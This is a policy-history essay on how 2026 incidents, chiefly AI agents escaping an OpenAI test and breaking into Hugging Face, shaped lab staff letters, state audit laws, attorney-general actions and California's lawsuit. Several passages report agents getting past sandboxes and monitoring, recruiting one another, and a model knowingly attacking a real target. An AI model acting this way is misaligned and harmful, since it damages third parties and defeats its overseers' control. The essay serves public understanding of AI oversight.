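By the spring of 2026, the labs were supplying much of the evidence for these campaigns. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, the company became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

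In his June essay, Amodei argued that it was time to go beyond transparency. He wanted models above a set amount of computing power to pass outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed, an approach he compared to the FAA's treatment of aircraft. He thought AI might one day need much tougher rules, like those for nuclear materials, but did not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

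Anthropic published a draft law with the essay and promised to back it with substantial funding. So when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, at least one lab had a proposal ready.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, warned that the labs believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace people's ability to control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the frontier of automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

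Senior people at labs that compete for staff and customers signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, several of Anthropic's co-founders, and the heads of strategy and safety at Google DeepMind. Jan Leike, whose departure from OpenAI had helped prompt the 2024 letter, signed as an Anthropic employee. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, cited results from ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face.

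Support varied a great deal between labs. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the evening of launch:

| Lab | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are low partly because the totals include people in sales, law and other departments, and partly, thezvi thinks, because the organisers concentrated on senior staff. Anthropic supplied almost half the signatures. He found xAI's absence conspicuous.

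#### When did the drafting begin?

It is unclear when the organisers started, but it was probably before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, because otherwise they would have had only a week to agree on a text and collect names at rival companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios, and consulting a large company takes time. The content also suggests an earlier start, since the text is about automated research, which Anthropic had written about in June, and does not mention escaped agents.

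This evidence doesn't prove that the 2026 letter was under way before the attack. The Future of Life Institute published a longer letter only eight days after GPT-4's release, although the mistakes in it show the risk of working that fast. If the 2026 letter was already under way, the attack may have brought forward its launch or persuaded hesitant people to sign.

#### How rivals came to sign together

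Two nonprofits supported the letter: Encode, the group behind SB 53, and Guidelight AI Standards, led by Page Hedley and Adler. The employees who took it from desk to desk inside each lab have received much less attention.

The organisers had most of their signers by launch day. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signers, about 86% of the 1,324 that Willison later reported. Because the organisers collected names before publication, no employee had to be the first to sign publicly. Signers could also withhold their names, and 267 of those on the launch-day list did. One well-known OpenAI researcher said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers preferred to list him as "roon", the name he uses online.

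Amodei's signature was added later on the day the letter appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that he waited to avoid pressuring his employees, or that the organisers did not involve him until launch. Altman did not sign, but OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the letter.

Some observers suspected that the two companies had organised it and used the nonprofits to make it look like a staff initiative. Astral Codex Ten put the chance of this at about 30%. OpenAI's help with the wording makes this more plausible, but many signers risked little by joining, so an ordinary staff campaign could have attracted the same signers.

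#### Why the wording worked

thezvi credits the letter's success to three choices. The organisers asked for preparation without asking for action, they said "pacing" where earlier campaigns had said "pause", and they did not spell out the worst dangers. As a result, people could sign for quite different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. A colleague who signed said he was not in favour of stopping and would fight against a permanent pause.

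The signatures were also meant to inform other signers. Axios describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever its rivals do. If that is right, learning that rivals would like to slow down doesn't help, because each lab would still gain by breaking an agreement, so only enforcement would work.

Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, described a milder problem in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. In his view, many labs would stop if they knew the others would. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a public list of names can help solve it because every signer knows that the others have seen the list too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this "common knowledge" as his reason for signing.

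Hashim's description is plausible for the American labs, at least while their leaders are worried. The problem between the United States and China looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. There is no comparable list of Chinese researchers, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. That is why the signers asked for talks and for tools to check that both sides keep an agreement.

### From the letter to the September essay

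The letter did not immediately make the attack a major public issue. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August politicians were still talking mostly about data centres, which many communities did not want nearby. Interest grew after METR and Redwood published their investigation on 26 August. Platformer reported that alarmed messages spread within hours, followed by a new discussion of whether lawmakers should hurry to create ways to pace AI.

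On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote to the labs, calling coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe and urging them to set up a mutually agreed framework at once (New York State Assembly, 2026). The labs' employees, by contrast, had asked the government to act first. Schulman had wanted both the government and the labs to act, and suggested that labs start designing such arrangements before the government got involved.

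About two weeks after the METR report, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made a pacing agreement between American labs more viable. Within two days he had appeared on several national news programmes. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* reported that his posts had received 175 million views and that 27 members of Congress had shared them.

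Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed it within hours. In June he had wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but he now wanted the whole industry to develop AI more slowly. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed six days later, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies during tests in May. Meta had reported a similar case in August, so OpenAI was no longer the only company known to have had agents escape.

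The last major appeals of the year both came on 30 November. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, and Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Grande (2026) describes them as separate calls for tighter rules in which each company cited its own voluntary pauses. The date was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, so the companies may have chosen it independently.

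### What staff and outside groups each contribute

Lab employees have credibility that outside campaigners lack. A legislator can dismiss a protester as ignorant of the technology, but not the chief scientist of the company that builds it. Staff can also press their own managers. But they can't reveal confidential information, and those who signed in July commented only in a personal capacity.

Outside groups can host a letter that no single lab controls, speak to the press and draft bills. They also reduce legal risk, because agreements between rivals to limit what they produce can violate competition law. An OpenAI employee who signed the letter mentioned antitrust as one obstacle to a slowdown. A request to the government organised by nonprofits is legally safer than a private deal between labs, though an agreement to slow down would probably still need legal protection.

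Investigators such as METR supply facts that neither staff nor campaigners can publish on their own authority. Former employees often connect these groups because they understand the labs, know people who still work there, and no longer need an employer's permission to speak.

Some coordination happens in person. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an annual gathering in Berkeley of lab staff, activists, funders, politicians and journalists. One lab leader there said the Hugging Face attack had substantially increased his fear of losing control. Most sessions did not allow participants to identify speakers, which makes people more candid but prevents outsiders from seeing who agreed to what.

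### Where the allies disagree

Campaigners who want AI development to stop see pacing as too weak. Nate Soares thought the July letter was "decent by the standards of 2024", but objected that its first sentence, which says a good outcome is "not guaranteed", badly understates a danger that some experts put at 90% or more. He wrote that if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could restrain a self-improving machine.

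thezvi shares much of Soares's worry but thinks the organisers said as much as they could without losing the most valuable signers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei still rejected one in November as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would take the lead. By then, however, he supported blocking the training of models that reached certain thresholds without better safeguards, which for the lab concerned would be a pause.

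A "pacing" agreement would also be easy to evade if, as Nathan Lambert argued, nobody can measure the frontier. Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, still preferred the word to "pause".

Allies also differ over whom to persuade. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the field for having long worked privately with researchers, executives and policymakers. Sun describes a debate among effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much AI safety work, about whether to appear with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders or the right-wing broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The more technocratic campaigners feared that a mass movement would be destructive. By September, Soares had been on Carlson's show, and public anger about data centres had merged with alarm about escaped agents. The larger movement has more political influence, but many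 of its new members care about electricity bills or jobs and may be satisfied with a law that does nothing about loss of control.

Campaigns also face the question of whether to treat the labs as allies. In 2026, Michael Trazzi led marches on the headquarters of major AI companies to demand that each chief executive formally promise to pause if all the others did. Astral Codex Ten described the marches as slightly surreal, because some of these executives had already said something similar informally. It argued against asking one lab to stop alone, estimating that this would slow the field by less than 10%, since staff and computing power would move to rivals. It favored having a large company lobby for a joint slowdown. The formal promise is a good test of such an ally because it commits a lab to little unless its rivals agree, so a lab that refuses to make it is harder to believe when it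 claims to support a slowdown.

### What opponents say

A common objection to the July letter was that the signers could simply stop doing the work. The AI Daily Brief quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who summed up the request as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing", and notes that some of the critics worked in the industry. The usual reply, that a lone resignation changes nothing, is true, but the letter had 546 signers at Anthropic alone. They could have threatened to stop work together, which would have been a much bigger commitment than signing a letter.

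Others suspected the labs of wanting rules that would shut out rivals. The policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for the two leading US labs to seek limits on the whole sector. Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on its design. A limit on only the most advanced models would let followers catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the rules slowed everyone equally, or required tests that only rich companies could afford, the leaders would keep their positions. Amodei's June proposal applies only above a threshold of computing power, which spares small firms but not a well-funded newcomer.

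Slowing down could also be very expensive. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that US labs and policymakers feared handing the lead to China. Openly available models make slowing down harder, because a pacing agreement wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In the same weeks, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia supported a rival open letter defending such models. Hugging Face also used the attack to argue for open models, since one had helped it read the attackers' logs. As Birkland would expect, each side used the incident to support what it already wanted.

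The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most serious accusation, that effective altruists had orchestrated the slowdown campaign. It traced donations, past jobs and friendships linking the nonprofits, METR, Redwood and Anthropic. It also found that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that Calvin was among three people who shared the post within 15 minutes. His account was less than a week old.

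This is good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement with help. Planning an interview is normal in campaigning, though, and the newspaper produced nothing to suggest that anyone staged the attack or falsified the investigation. The personal ties are still worth knowing about. Readers of an outside review should be told if the reviewers and the campaigners share funders, especially when the review is used to argue for new laws.

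Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spend money on politics. The Stanford Review reported that Anthropic was the largest source of campaign contributions to Jay Obernolte and the second largest to Ted Lieu, two members of Congress who introduced AI bills on 23 July. It also said that Anthropic was the main funder of Public First, which finances a political committee called Jobs and Democracy. On the other side, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped launch Leading the Future in August 2025, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Fifteen months later, Brockman signed an essay calling for tighter rules.

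He may have changed his mind, or he may always have wanted national rules instead of state ones. Either way, a lab's spending is a better guide to which bills it will accept than its essays are. Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* had warned in 2025 that technology optimists and safety advocates would waste their strength by funding campaigns against each other, but both groups went on to fund such campaigns.

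### How much did timing matter?

Three of the open letters came out within about three weeks of a clear trigger, but their results were very different.

| Campaign | Nearest trigger | Time since trigger | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8 days | Wide publicity, no pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None in particular | n/a | Lab heads acknowledged the risk |
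| Right to warn, June 2024 | Departures from OpenAI | About 3 weeks | Some legal protection in 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Legislative calendar | n/a | Veto |
| SB 53, 2025 | Legislative calendar, after the veto | 1 year | Law |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None in particular | n/a | Wide publicity, no ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | 7 days | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |

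Publishing soon after a major event isn't enough to win the labs' support. The pause letter and the July letter each came out about a week after an event that dominated AI news, but the labs rejected the pause letter and embraced the July letter. The July organisers asked for less, had insiders on their side and could point to actual harm, so the difference in results can't be credited to any one of these advantages.

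Leaders of AI companies have indicated that the attack mattered. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, presented the letter as a plea that followed warning shots. But Nolan reported that David Krueger, founder of the AI nonprofit Evitable, thought many signers felt a general unease that had several causes. Later accounts can also get the order of events wrong. In the ChinaTalk discussion in September, Sun placed the letter before the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI's disclosure had come first.

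The slow rise in attention suggests that campaigners have more than the first week after an incident to act. The attack became a much larger public issue after the investigation and Coxon's resignation, which came about five and seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. New facts and a sympathetic witness renewed interest in an incident that might otherwise have dropped out of the news. But OpenAI, Anthropic and others kept disclosing incidents during those weeks, so some of the interest would probably have come anyway.

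The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* could settle part of the question of how the attack helped the letter by publishing how many people had signed by 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure. If 900 people had signed by then, the attack helped mainly with publicity, but if only 50 had, it probably created most of the letter's support.

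## Did governments act because of the 2026 incidents?

US officials opened several investigations of OpenAI because of the attack on Hugging Face, and California sued the company over it in November. It is less clear how much the incidents contributed to the new laws and agreements of that autumn, because many had begun earlier or had other causes as well. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July 2026, so the attack could at most speed up or reshape anything officials had started before then.

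The four tests for crediting a lab's change to an incident (timing, stated reason, earlier plans and comparison with others) also work for governments.

### California's audit laws

Illinois enacted its audit law on 6 July, 15 days before the attack was disclosed, so the attack can't explain the law. The law shows that a state can pass rules on AI audits without a famous incident.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 predate the disclosure, although they look more like a response because Governor Gavin Newsom signed them afterwards, on 9 September. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Legislators introduced both bills on 21 February 2025, 17 months before the disclosure, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) and the California Assembly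 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The Assembly had passed AB 1405 by June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1405* (2025).

SB 813 stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025. Its sponsors revived it in January 2026, when it passed the Senate 31 to 7, and an Assembly committee approved it on 1 July. The bill was therefore advancing well before anyone outside OpenAI knew about escaped agents.

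The attack may still have made the last stage easier. Seven senators voted against SB 813 in January, but none did when it returned to the Senate on 30 August. However, the bill had changed by then, and some of the seven may have preferred the new version. Legislators also waived several procedural rules in late August, but the session was due to end on the 31st, so the waivers don't necessarily suggest alarm.

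SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, gave a reason for it that predates the 2026 incidents. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as carrying out a recommendation from the 2025 report by Newsom's expert panel. McNerney also said that people had learned "just this week" that powerful AI threatened humanity, but he didn't mention Hugging Face.

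The laws are also milder than one would expect from a frightened legislature. SB 813 doesn't require any AI company to undergo an audit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An early version of AB 1405 would have opened the register in 2027, but the signed version allows until 2029, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows. The day after signing both bills, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that does require independent audits, for child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The difference may have good technical reasons, since auditors have no settled standard for judging a sandbox, but it doesn't suggest that the July attack had made frontier labs the legislature's most urgent concern.

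Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both audit laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on models' capabilities. Supporting the laws committed OpenAI to little, because neither forces it to hire an auditor. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would set a separate standard while national and international ones were still developing.

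Newsom's next step looks more like a response to the incidents. On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, he issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked experts how to strengthen the state's existing AI safety laws. The order raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier labs and developing a government-verified "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

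In the nine days between the signing and the order, Amodei published his first essay on pacing and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI. The idea of on-site verifiers may well have come from the labs. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons, so the attack probably influenced the order indirectly. Even so, if the auditor register is among the accelerated items, it would open around the start of 2028, a year later than the early version of the bill proposed.

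### The attorneys general

State attorneys general moved much faster than legislators. By 4 August, two weeks after the disclosure, 15 of them had ordered OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The group, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data-privacy laws, in a letter quoted by City & State Pennsylvania (2026).

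This is one of the clearest cases of an incident causing an official action. The letter was about preserving evidence of the attack, so nobody could have planned it before the attack happened.

On 24 August Alabama went further and announced a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) called the attack a "massive" data breach. That exaggerates the known harm to customers, since the agents reached only five of their datasets.

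Pennsylvania's attorney general made a more important mistake. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI had not released the model. Lawmakers who believe the danger began with a release may write rules for releases and not for internal testing, although the July attack happened during a test.

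The attorneys general acted quickly partly because many states were already in conflict with OpenAI. Florida had sued the company before the attack, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence, as the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported. By November at least eight states were suing over harm from ChatGPT, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### The federal response

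Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. Two days is very little time to write a bill and find support for it, so they almost certainly drafted theirs before the disclosure.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, seems to have started even earlier. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. According to Axios, the inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the attack. The incidents therefore did not cause the inquiry, though they may have given the investigators new questions.

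Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry is easier to attribute to the attack, because Axios described it as an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. He opened it in the second week of September, about two weeks after METR and Redwood published their findings. That timing supports the view that new facts can revive political interest in an incident.

President Trump was much less willing to restrict the labs. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

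The incidents probably contributed to the accord. OpenAI had paused much of its training only days earlier, and it is unlikely that the president took up outside auditors and internal controls that week by coincidence. But the companies also had a reason to want a voluntary agreement, because it could weaken the case for a binding one. In an article carried by Mondaq, the law firm WilmerHale wrote that the executives had come to Washington to endorse self-regulation over government oversight.

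The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a broader dialogue in the same week, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported. They had already held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the summit also dealt with trade, so the incidents did not create the relationship, but they may have influenced what the leaders discussed. A channel for incidents is easier to justify after agents from one country have entered a government portal in another, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

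### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the most serious legal challenge on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. He had announced a formal investigation in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about how carefully it tested them.

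- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI made misleading statements about its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society.

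The unfair competition claim depends heavily on what OpenAI told the public. The California Attorney General says the company repeatedly described its monitoring as robust and its sandboxes as secure. OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents repeatedly got past their restrictions in the weeks before the attack, which makes any such statements from that period hard to defend. The state still has to show which statements were misleading when OpenAI made them, such as claims about safeguards it already knew had failed rather than ones that failed later.

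The nuisance claim is more ambitious because the July attack directly hit one company, and the state wants the court to consider everyone who might be attacked next. Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack* quotes the state's warning about power grids, hospitals and banks. Courts have disagreed about how much nuisance law covers. Three former makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts found that they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's case differs from both because the alleged danger comes from the company's own testing, not from something it sold.

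#### What the state wants

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the fullest account of the remedies. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the state can add others.

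The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to, the total would be about $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500 per violation). If it counted misleading statements separately for each customer who saw them, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, after the trial judge counted individual misleading communications about pelvic implants as violations.

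A court order could matter more than the money because it could require OpenAI to keep some of the changes it made voluntarily, such as its new monitoring, which it can otherwise end whenever it likes. The suit could create these lasting obligations even if OpenAI settled before a trial.

The case could also answer factual questions that outsiders have been unable to. Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. In a lawsuit, the state can also ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, including those about the warning signs of 27 June. A settlement might keep such evidence private.

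#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified.

This is largely true. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents involving their models in 2026. But Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's July attack was also much larger than any other known case, so a prosecutor with limited staff had good reason to start with OpenAI.

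The reply is weaker as a defence, because a company isn't excused from taking care just because its competitors are careless. It could even support the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable, since OpenAI should have expected it if every lab knew that agents might escape.

No court had ruled on either claim when the first reports of the suit appeared. Six days after filing, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

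Bonta took a political risk by suing. The Los Angeles Times reported that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state therefore has a financial interest in OpenAI's success, which may make a settlement attractive to both sides.

### Rogue AI or negligence?

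OpenAI and Bonta agree on much of what happened in July but disagree about what it means. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now bypass technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Bonta dismissed talk of "rogue AI" as science fiction and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth first.

OpenAI and Bonta each benefit from their own explanation. If the main cause is what AI can now do, the whole industry shares OpenAI's problem and OpenAI's models look impressive. Bonta can use existing laws without waiting for Congress if the main cause is carelessness.

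The two explanations also lead to different remedies. If a lab can't yet make its agents behave reliably, it needs better alignment research, and all labs need shared standards for testing agents. OpenAI accordingly says it wants to work with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry. If a lab knew how to contain its agents but neglected to, penalties and court orders can give it a stronger reason to be careful.

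Both sides have compared AI to cars. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, once likened AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping it. Bonta argues that nobody may build or test a car or a toy that can hurt people without proper safeguards. Altman and Pachocki's comparison spreads responsibility across society, while Bonta's leaves it with the manufacturer. Driving became safer both because governments built better roads and because they held carmakers responsible for defects.

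Negligence is a more likely explanation if a careful lab with the same models would have prevented the attack. The evidence for this is strong, because OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July knowing that agents had taken over one of its systems. It did not have to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular to see that restarting was dangerous.

The models' capabilities mattered too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Few security teams had dealt with hundreds of agents dividing up work and recruiting one another. A careful lab might have stopped the tests in time, but its models would still have been inclined to do this. Anthropic's incidents also involved a careless setup, and in one of them the model knowingly attacked a real target.

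The most convincing explanation is that carelessness let the agents out and that their abilities and training made this dangerous. A remedy for only one of these causes would leave the other in place. A judge can order OpenAI to isolate its tests and stop a run after an alert, but an order to train a trustworthy model wouldn't help if OpenAI doesn't know how. If the isolation works, people may wrongly conclude that the whole problem is solved. Research and voluntary standards do little to stop a manager from restarting a test to meet a deadline.

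SB 813 creates a small link between voluntary audits and lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the system was audited under a state-recognised standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Labs may therefore choose to be audited to strengthen their defence, but they have this incentive only if lawsuits like California's have a realistic chance of success.

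Lawsuits can discourage labs from giving warnings as well as from disclosing incidents. The state notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control. It would be better for courts to blame a lab for failing to act on its warnings than for giving them, but the two can easily be confused in a complaint.

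### Which actions did the incidents cause?

The table gives the most likely effect of the incidents on each action.

| Official action | Date in 2026 | Already under way on 21 July? | Likely effect of the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | 6 July | Yes, already enacted | None |
| Obernolte's and Lieu's bills | 23 July | Almost certainly | Little or none on the drafting |
| Letter from 15 attorneys general | By 4 August | No | Caused it |
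| Alabama's subpoena | 24 August | No | Caused it |
| Hawley's inquiry | September | No sign of it | Caused it |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | 9 September | Yes, since February 2025 | May have eased their passage |
| Newsom's executive order | 18 September | The laws it speeds up were | Probably sped up the deadlines |
| US–China incident channel | 25 September | Earlier AI talks had taken place | May have shaped the agenda |
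| White House Accord | 29 September | No sign of it | Probably contributed |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Yes, according to Axios | May have changed its focus |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | No | Caused it |

The incidents had their clearest effects where officials could use powers they already had. An attorney general can send a letter or a subpoena within days, while legislators have to draft a new law, schedule it and win a majority for it. Legislators alarmed in July could vote for an existing bill in August, but they had little time to write a stronger one before California's session ended.

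The attack may still lead to legislation of its own. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act almost 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. A federal AI law that took as long after the attack would pass in December 2027.
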